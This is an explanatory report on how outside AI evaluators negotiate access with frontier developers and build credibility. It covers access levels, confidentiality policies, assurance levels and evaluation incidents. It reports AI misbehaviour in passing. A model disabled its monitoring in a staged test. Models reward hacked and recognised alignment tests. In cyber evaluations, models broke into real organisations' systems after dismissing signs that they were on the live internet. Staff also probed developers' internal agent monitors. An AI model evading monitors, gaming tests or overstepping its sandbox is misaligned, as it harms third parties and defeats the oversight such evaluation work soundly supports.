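# How new third-party AI evaluators can work with established developers

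## What third-party evaluators do and why they depend on developers

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's models, or assesses the developer's safety practices, and forms its own conclusions. The developers most relevant here are established companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that already build leading AI models. Much of the outside testing checks whether a model could pose severe dangers, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or acting against the wishes of the people running it. Some of this testing, called pre-deployment evaluation, takes place before a model's public release.

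Governments, customers and the public have reason to want these answers from someone other than the company that sells the model, but that company usually decides what an outside evaluator may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

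### Testing, reviewing and auditing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. The term most often refers to capability testing, which measures what a model can do. An evaluator writes a set of tasks, such as finding a security hole in software, runs the model on each task repeatedly and counts the successes.

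Interpreting a model's failures is the hard part of evaluating it. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, because its safety training made it refuse, or because the evaluator gave it poor tools. A test that misses a dangerous capability produces a false negative, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited access makes false negatives more likely. Evaluators therefore ask for versions of a model that do not refuse requests. They also ask for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, because this can help them tell a refusal from a lack of skill.

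Other tests measure propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when a situation gives it room to misbehave. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from OpenAI's published notes on its o1 model. The testers gave the model a goal, along with signs that someone was monitoring its actions and would shut it down for pursuing that goal. The model tried to deactivate the monitoring in 5% of cases. This figure describes how often o1 tried to do so in one staged situation, rather than whether it was capable of it, and a different staging could well produce a different figure.

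An evaluator can review a risk report without doing any new testing. A risk report is a developer's argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. But in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the case about AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of model use, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

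Audits cover the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Such an auditor would interview staff and read governance records as well as run tests. In their view, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist for leading AI companies by the end of 2025. However, they counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

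Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence and finds it "pretty weird" that writers on auditing so often conflate the two. He suspects that most of the facts relevant to a serious risk analysis will come from the developer, which would leave the analyst several steps away from whoever ran any given test. He also thinks the two jobs plausibly call for very different skills. If he is right, a new evaluator has to choose between them early, because generating facts requires access to the model, analysing evidence requires the developer's documents, and a developer can grant one and refuse the other.

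### Who counts as a third party

A developer that tests its own model is a first-party evaluator, and a contractor it hires to test the model is a second-party evaluator. Third-party evaluators are neither the developer nor its contractors. Bommasani and colleagues say that third parties are more numerous, come from a wider range of backgrounds and have no "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers.

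Few evaluators of unreleased models could strictly meet that last condition, since they generally have to sign an agreement to get access. Adan and colleagues offer a more usable standard. Under it, evaluators are independent when they can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or their infrastructure provider. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to sustain this work over time. An organisation can meet one part of this standard and fail another. For example, it may be free to publish whatever it likes but run its experiments on computing credits that the provider can withdraw.

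Several of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Apollo Research, founded as a nonprofit, is known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue a goal their users did not intend. Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave and what happens inside them. SecureBio focuses on whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster.

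Commercial firms sell similar work. Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5's abilities in that field. Faculty, a British applied-AI company, tests models alongside its broader consulting business.

The UK government also has its own body for researching and testing advanced models, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a comparable role in the United States. According to Brundage and colleagues, their testing has identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release.

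### What each side has and can withhold

The developer owns the model and the data behind it, and sets the release timetable. The evaluator has expertise that the developer may not have in-house, and may have credibility that the developer lacks when it reports on itself.

Brundage and colleagues argue that rigorous outside scrutiny can help a developer find problems before they become costly incidents, win over hesitant business and government customers, and gather evidence of reasonable care to use in court. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would do more of this work if developers accepted the argument, so its claims call for some caution. Still, established developers have taken part in outside assessments that no law required, so they evidently see some benefit.

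Developers also see drawbacks to giving outsiders deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of how to get round a model's safeguards, and could embarrass the company by making worrying behaviour public. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator working for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Someone inside the company also has to set up the access and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably contain these problems, but concede that a company may lack staff with the experience or time to put such safeguards in place.

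The evaluator wants access to the model, information about how the developer built and tested it, and enough time. The developer can limit each of these separately. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Good access does not make up for too little time if the evaluator cannot rerun a test that went wrong.

An evaluator who waits for the public release avoids the negotiation but gets a weaker result. Safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits can leave the evaluator with too few runs for a statistically sound result. By then, any harm may also have begun. The evaluator may still need permission even after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing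 their account or facing legal action. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only ordinary user access, and a select few had earlier or deeper access.

A developer can also withhold its next model. An evaluator that has spent months building tests and hiring specialists for pre-deployment work has a lot to lose if it is not invited back, and its staff can recognise this without any threat from the developer. Adan and colleagues, drawing on the researcher Meredith Whittaker, argue that dependence on industry infrastructure creates an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. This pressure is difficult to measure because a finding that an evaluator chose not to pursue leaves little trace.

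Adan and colleagues studied a more visible kind of dependence. They examined twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and recorded who designed each one and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it used. Evaluators who controlled the design but not those resources were at most partly independent. Most of the projects were very different from safety testing at a leading AI company, and a documentary study of so few cases cannot show how common the pattern is. But there is a similar pattern among government institutes. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running any models.

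How much an evaluator depends on developers varies with what else it does. Buck Shlegeris says losing official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" for Redwood Research but would not threaten its existence, because the group does not rely on them much. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, which removes one form of leverage they could have over it, but it makes significant use of free tokens (the units in which companies meter use of their models).

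Evaluators have some leverage of their own. They can decline a job whose conditions would make the result meaningless, or refuse to let a company present a quick look as a thorough check. An evaluator that publishes ratings can also mark a company down for what it will not reveal, but this puts the evaluator's credibility at risk. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a site that graded developers, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then said they found the site less credible. They knew more about their own security than the raters did, and an evaluator without inside access will often know less than the company it rates.

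### The early tests, 2023–2024

In 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team later became METR. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it acknowledged large gaps in the team's access. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) to see what it might then achieve. It also did not have the version that OpenAI launched, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the launched model's risky capabilities would require ARC to run experiments with the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

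Some observers nonetheless mistook the tests for audits. METR corrected them in 2024, writing, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did the work under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect release decisions. METR said it wanted formal arrangements and access commitments for third-party evaluators but did not yet have them. By making the statement, METR gave up some prestige but stopped the companies' customers and critics from reading more into the tests than they could support.

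Outside testing remained rare during this time. Based on the public record in spring 2024, METR seemed to have had no special access to an unreleased model since the first half of 2023, and other evaluators had little. The visible exceptions came from Google DeepMind, which had given UK AISI minimal access to a model and had let a small set of outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. Those groups had black-box access, meaning they could send the model inputs and read its outputs but could not see its internals or training. They could also turn its safety filters down or off.

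By 2026, METR had piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It had also tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside their companies.

### Deference, non-competition and collaboration

An evaluator that cannot force a developer to give it access has to make itself acceptable to that developer. It can do this in three broad ways.

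Deference means accepting the developer's terms on scope, timing, review or publication in order to gain or keep access. ARC Evals deferred in 2023 when it worked under agreements that gave it no right to publish.

Non-competition means that an evaluator doesn't build rival products, pass one developer's knowledge to its rivals, or take sides among developers. This addresses the fear that know-how will travel between companies. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model or which developer it comes from, and they discuss it by code name.

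Collaboration means joint work that gives the developer something useful, such as research, a review of its risk report or an analysis of an incident. One example is METR's 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another is embedded evaluation, in which an evaluator's staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its employees.

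The three words are descriptive labels that evaluators do not use to classify themselves. Most evaluators mix the approaches, as METR has, and a single promise can fall under two of them. For example, an evaluator that agrees not to mention an unreleased model to anyone is both deferring to the developer on publication and keeping the news from that developer's rivals.

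## Becoming credible before a developer grants access

A new evaluator has no track record to show developers or the public. Before a developer lets an outsider test an unreleased model, it wants evidence that the outsider is competent and can keep a secret. The public wants evidence of independence, meaning that the evaluator would report a bad result about a company whose cooperation it needs.

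A new evaluator also has no recognised qualification to show. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a report on a workshop that October, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI points to the lack of a clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust on which subjects. Developers therefore have to judge newcomers largely by their published work and by the people who vouch for them.

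The demands of the two audiences conflict most over what an evaluator may say. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff may use only public information when commenting on developers. The policy also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because outsiders could then draw conclusions from a refusal to answer. This protects developers but makes it harder for the public to learn which ones have denied METR access.

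When it launched, Apollo Research promised that if its tools proved too weak to assess dangerous models, it would make this widely known and argue against developing and deploying such models. This public commitment gives people a reason to trust the evaluator, but it could also give a cautious developer a reason to delay granting access.

### Building a record in public

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with a team of eight and focused mainly on strategic deception, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. ARC Evals was then testing models for a wider range of capabilities, including the ability to copy themselves or acquire resources. Apollo called its own approach "narrow and deep" and ARC's "broad and less deep". A small team that studies one question can learn more about it than a developer's staff have time to, but it risks choosing a question that developers don't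 think matters.

Apollo planned its work so that some of it would be useful even if no developer ever gave it access. It would study both how models behave and what happens inside them (a field called interpretability), and it could publish advances in both. But it expected sufficiently capable models to fool any test that looked only at behaviour. To audit those models, it would need to see inside them, so it hoped to set up pilot projects with developers as soon as possible.

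Apollo Research's best-known early result was a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit, which showed that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive its user. Apollo Research (2024) lists the BBC, Bloomberg and the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission among those who referred to it. Such a demonstration shows that a behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Still, it brought a group only months old to the attention of senior officials.

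Paid and cooperative work followed within the first year. UK AISI contracted Apollo to build tests for deception. OpenAI had it red-team a fine-tuning service (look for ways to make it go wrong) before launch. An unnamed developer consulted it on part of a responsible scaling policy, a company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. These jobs were more modest than the audits of leading models that Apollo aimed to do when it launched, but they gave one or two developers and one government direct experience of its staff.

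Apollo also had to raise money that year. It had started with enough to begin work, but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for the first twelve months and could use a further $7–10 million. By May 2024 it had received philanthropic money from seven sources, signed two commercial contracts and grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Fundraising took much more of its leaders' time than they had expected. Some of the people it wanted to hire or keep went to industry instead, because Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or match the salaries. At launch, Apollo had said that its funding would ideally be philanthropic or public because it was wary of the incentives of for-profit auditing, though it later changed its legal form.

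Apollo openly described several of its mistakes. It had kept its interpretability research private for six months because it worried that publishing would help others build more capable models, but missing out on outside feedback was a bigger loss than it had expected. It tried to develop a new interpretability framework from scratch in about nine months, which made the parts hard to check separately. It also thought it should have appointed official advisers earlier. By April 2024 it had three, the researchers Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo. Apollo valued their detailed feedback, but well-known advisers can also vouch for an organisation that developers have never worked with.

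Harmony Intelligence got a similar start with only four research engineers. It is a public benefit company, a for-profit company that gives its mission equal weight with shareholder returns. Its co-founder and chief executive said in a talk titled *Third-Party Evals* that it had worked with two leading AI developers, a major government and a research funder in its first year, mostly measuring one catastrophic risk at a time. It had also published a paper on automated red-teaming and helped the MIT FutureTech group with the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks.

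He attributed much of this to the design of the tests. Many evaluations, he said, produce results that change nobody's mind about the risk, so Harmony tried to measure things that would matter if found, such as a large shift in cybersecurity. It also checked whether each test measured what it was meant to measure. For example, a model's high score on a set of questions doesn't show that it makes an attacker more dangerous unless the evaluator knows how people perform without the model.

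His other advice was more practical. Much of the work is ordinary software engineering, such as starting virtual machines and clearing everything left over from one run before the next. Harmony also asked developers and governments about their constraints and delivered what it could within them, instead of giving up when the ideal version wasn't possible. This is sensible for a firm with no leverage, but a newcomer that always adapts to its partners' limits may end up running tests that cannot reveal much.

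Apollo and Harmony were describing their own experiences, and evaluators that never found a partner have less reason to publish their lessons. These accounts therefore show how a newcomer can gain access to a developer, but not how often newcomers succeed.

A test that others come to rely on may do more for an evaluator's credibility than any single finding. METR's time-horizon measure estimates the longest task an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. In 2026 OpenAI cited it as an example of how to compare models fairly, which is useful support from a company whose models METR tests.

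### Putting secrecy into writing

METR published an outline of its confidentiality and security rules in February 2026, and a newcomer could copy much of it. Researchers use code names for unreleased models, and those working on each evaluation keep a private copy of its code. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on a room-booking screen or a bet on a public prediction market. Staff keep a log of slips and near misses.

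Under the communication rules, staff may share specific findings, such as that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. Outside official statements, they should avoid sweeping remarks. If a staff member said that no developer has anything close to a certain capability, a listener could reasonably take this as a hint about unreleased models.

Codenames and training cost little, but METR also restricts logins to approved devices, monitors its systems for signs of intrusion and has its security tested at least once a year, which takes money and specialist staff. These measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time. A developer's security team will recognise that certification, but a four-person evaluator may be able to offer only its own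 assurances that its security is adequate.

### What OpenAI counts as a valid test

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives the company's view of what makes an outside evaluation valid. OpenAI asks evaluators to say which of three claims they are testing: that a model can do something, that its safeguards hold up against attack, or that it does better than another model under the same conditions.

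The right harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and the chance to retry) depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To measure what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build. Models being compared should get the same tasks, scoring and budget. A test of safeguards should use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

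These choices can change a result considerably. When UK AISI raised the budget in one set of cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should describe a score that is still rising in this way as a lower bound. An evaluator with little money can still publish a valid result by doing so, but it can't use a low score to show that a model is safe.

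The guidance also lists five problems that can distort a score:

- The model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task (reward hacking).
- It refuses the task.
- It has already seen the answers, or can look them up (contamination).
- The task itself is faulty, for example because a file is missing.
- The model deliberately does badly (sandbagging).

METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much such checks can matter. The model's raw results gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. After people reviewed its successes and threw out those that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

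A new evaluator can do much of this without OpenAI's help. It can write new tasks and keep them private, read a sample of the model's attempts from each evaluation, and publish the budget, tools, scoring method and number of refusals. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, its coding agent.

Other checks need access that only the developer can grant. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of those samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. An evaluator that saw only the answers would have missed this reason to be cautious about the result. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models'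 reasoning since GPT-5.

The guidance comes from a company whose models are under test, so a newcomer should not treat it as a neutral standard. Most of its advice would make evaluators better at finding dangerous capabilities, which counts in its favour. It is not meant to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, the subject Apollo is known for.

### Testing without permission

Anyone with an account can start testing a public model, but researchers who do so risk account bans and legal threats. Adan and colleagues note that these risks have prompted calls for a "safe harbour", which Longpre and others proposed in 2024. A developer that adopted it would promise in advance not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing its models in good faith.

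Speakers at the 2024 workshop gave several reasons why the existing protection for software testers is not enough. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law needed to explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs, as well as security tests. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test software for a living, said that AI lacked that field's settled rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when. A flaw in one developer's model can also affect every company that has built a product on that model. Deb Raji, who has worked as an auditor, said that AI auditors lacked protection against retaliation.

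Developers can find it hard to tell a researcher from an attacker, because both may send a model the same requests. One way round this is a formal programme that invites people to look for flaws under agreed rules. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs such programmes and so has a commercial interest in them, said they had reduced the legal risk for participants. However, a programme helps only with the kinds of testing that its rules allow.

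OpenAI has since done more for evaluators it chooses to work with. In its 2026 guidance, it offers them access to its models' reasoning where they need it and advice on getting the best performance from the models, but it does not promise to protect the accounts of people who test without an invitation. In November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it agreed to give "deep access" to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Neither step directly helps a newcomer. A newcomer can start with models that anyone may download and run, because no developer can then suspend its account, but the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

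### How evaluators lose credibility

Irregular was well established by the summer of 2026. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reported that it had roughly 45 employees and $80 million in venture funding. Then it emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into real organisations' systems during Irregular's cybersecurity tests. In the exercises, a model had to find a piece of hidden information in a simulated network. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet.

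Anthropic discovered the problem in July, when it searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed the separate attack on Hugging Face. It told Irregular on July 27 and the public on July 30. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on July 29. OpenAI disclosed it in early August, and Meta followed within days. Google did not confirm its case until September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the relevant developers in late July.

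The parties described the cause differently. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Either of them could have checked the internet connection beforehand or watched the tests as they ran, and Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic placed the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured test environment. Meta said in August that it was still investigating.

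Irregular accepted that it had made an error. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explained that its engineers had given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain, and had missed the overlap when they checked. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually at a late stage, and that it typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been configured, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

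Irregular also said that all the public disclosures concerned one underlying issue, which began in a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January 2026. The open internet connection could be the common issue, but then the fault affected more than one scenario.

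The models' behaviour also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. It still believed that properly isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents.

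Irregular's silence made matters worse in public. On August 7, the firm declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Six weeks later, Google confirmed that it had. Irregular said it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. A developer might value that discretion in a contractor, but to the public it looked as though the firm was keeping quiet for its clients.

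Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with Irregular. But Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, so newcomers will face a higher bar because of an established firm's mistake. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that clients also need a way to find out months later whether their tests ran on a faulty set-up. A newcomer could offer this from the start by recording the exact configuration of every run.

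UK AISI had its own incident that summer, when AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. OpenAI says that, in the activity involving its models, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28 and staff contained the problem within about an hour. UK AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was ready to resume most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests.

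METR's security failures were less serious, but they show the limits of written rules. In March 2026, a month after METR published its outline, someone stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. A METR researcher had left the key on a personal server, in an app with a faulty login check. Staff were accustomed to heavy usage, and METR had no spending limit because the developer had donated the credits.

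In May, attackers looked for weaknesses in METR's public systems, possibly hoping to reach unreleased models. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results that mistakenly included some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never got in through it.

METR (2026) published an account of both incidents at the end of August. Since the incidents, it had hired a security lead, separated its public website tools from its internal systems and added spending alerts. It also said that an initial scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking outsiders during its own evaluations. METR disclosed that several AI companies saw the post before publication and that it made minor wording changes in response to their comments. This disclosure lets readers judge the companies' influence, and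 a new evaluator could do the same without extra resources.

### Who is left out

Building a record takes money, computing power and contacts, and some groups start with far more of these than others. Irregular's two founders had worked in AI research at IBM and in Google's research department. Many members of Apollo's first team had already worked together. Three of the four organisations in OpenAI's November 2026 agreements were already well-known evaluators. Newcomers without these advantages may have to produce much stronger public work to get the same attention.

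Adan and colleagues show how hard it can be to produce that work with temporary support, which all twelve of the African projects they studied relied on. The team behind IrokoBench, a language benchmark, used five short-term sources of computing credits and had to apply for each separately. None of the projects documented having access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the release decision.

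Adan and colleagues classed only two of the twelve as having high independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time for one study. The SAfriSenti project in South Africa mostly used its institutions' own hardware and relied on volunteers to label data. Neither needed much computing power by the standards of a leading AI company, but both controlled what they had. These were mainly tests of language technology, and testing a leading model for severe risks would cost far more.

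Wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint exercises run by government AI institutes, where the lead institutes ran the models. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them, and the published reports do not show whether Canada chose not to. This division of work can affect quality as well as status. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring tools.

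A group without computing power or model access can still criticise other people's tests. Qhala, for example, led a critique of the medical benchmark HealthBench from public documents, without running any models. Adan and colleagues count this as real intellectual independence, but they point out that putting the critique's proposed alternative into practice would require infrastructure that someone else controls.

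## How access is granted, from public interfaces to embedded staff

An outside evaluator may spend a few days sending questions to an unreleased model, or eleven weeks inside the company that built it. Charnock and colleagues compare such arrangements by what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

### Access to the model

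Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access before release, sometimes with the model's chain of thought, is enough to find dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies and ways around the safeguards. If the developer also switches off the filters and provides a version of the model that does not refuse requests, the evaluator can estimate how much difference the safeguards make.

Black-box testing is much more convincing when it finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none. A model that has written working attack code can clearly write it. But if a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing that answer, while an attacker who keeps asking would eventually get it.

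Grey-box access shows the evaluator part of the model's inner workings. It might include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. The evaluator can use them to calculate the probability of a particular answer without waiting for the model to produce it, so the results depend less on luck. However, the evaluator has to know which answer to look for, and a dangerous answer can take many forms.

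With white-box access, the evaluator can see all of the model's internals and can fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can help show whether a model that does badly on a test lacks the skill. If a little extra training produces a large improvement, the model probably had the skill already. Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which testers who could see a model's internal state found its weaknesses more effectively than testers who saw only its answers.

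The right level of access depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model needs white-box access, because the thief would have it too. Black-box access somewhat deeper than a customer's may be enough to find out whether customers could misuse a product with its safeguards in place. If the evaluator fails to get a dangerous answer even with the filters off, customers who have to get past them will probably fail too.

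### Information about the model

Evaluators may also want to know about a model's training data, safeguards, planned deployment and results in the developer's own tests. This information helps them check the developer's claims and spot risks the developer did not test for. Several 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk claims show how much difference it can make.

*Review of the CB risk determination* used public information to assess Anthropic's conclusion about the chemical and biological risk from its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The reviewers noticed that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence, which they could not examine. They called for independent verification and thought an assessor would need, at a minimum, all the non-public data behind the conclusion and answers to follow-up questions.

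At the next level of access, evaluators read the developer's private documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with this access can judge whether a document's conclusions follow from its evidence, but they cannot tell what it leaves out.

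Third-party evaluators can still expose a weak argument, as METR did with the survey of 16 Anthropic staff in the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied on the survey because its models had reached the top scores on most of its tests, so those tests could no longer settle the question.

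METR had much more information for its review of the same topic in the August report, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

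The same investigation shows what an evaluator can miss if it sees only public models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would support the reassuring conclusion that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. With unreleased models included, the figures showed a lasting acceleration. That trend is dangerous to miss because AI that speeds up AI research could leave developers with less time to prepare safeguards for each new model.

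An evaluator's access to private material can also benefit readers who never see it. When Anthropic published a shortened version of its 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) had seen the evidence behind it, so METR could tell readers that the public version marked the redactions accurately and that Anthropic's stated reasons justified them on balance.

### Time, and how the parts combine

In the arrangements that Charnock and colleagues surveyed, outside evaluators had between zero and more than 20 working days to test a model before release. With only a few days, an evaluator mostly has to run tests it has already written. With more time, it can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. The evaluator also needs the developer to keep the same version available, because it may be unable to repeat its earlier results if the developer updates the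 model halfway through.

With the right access, even one person can find new vulnerabilities in a few weeks. In March 2026, METR reported that an employee had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new weaknesses. They published their results in October. Neither exercise could have taken place through a public interface, because customers cannot reach these monitoring systems.

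Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into three access levels, which they match to wording in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. They think it might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk to society at large.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
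- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a model with a step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluator's result.

A new evaluator can use this to justify its request, asking for the level of access that matches the size of the new model's jump rather than for as much as possible. However, the developer usually knows the size of the jump first and may not share it until the tests are nearly due.

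### AI Assurance Levels

The access levels describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence readers should place in a finished audit. An audit's level depends mainly on how much the auditor had to rely on the company's own claims.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of leading models.

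AAL-2 requires the auditor to use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company, including those from how it uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

An auditor at AAL-3 or AAL-4 would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 could rule out any serious deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet. To rule out deception, an auditor would need a way to confirm, for example, that the company had not secretly trained a second model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, governments and philanthropists pay for research and early trials to make these levels feasible.

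An auditor might need to examine the model's internals, training records, governance records and figures on how the company divides its computing power, and to interview staff. Brundage and colleagues say the depth of access should be proportional to the audit's scope and level of assurance. By this description, METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 looks closer in depth to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But it concentrated on one topic, while a full AAL-2 audit would cover the whole company.

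Any of these audits can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. An evaluator that visits once a year cannot easily tell when a finding has expired.

### Why developers limit access

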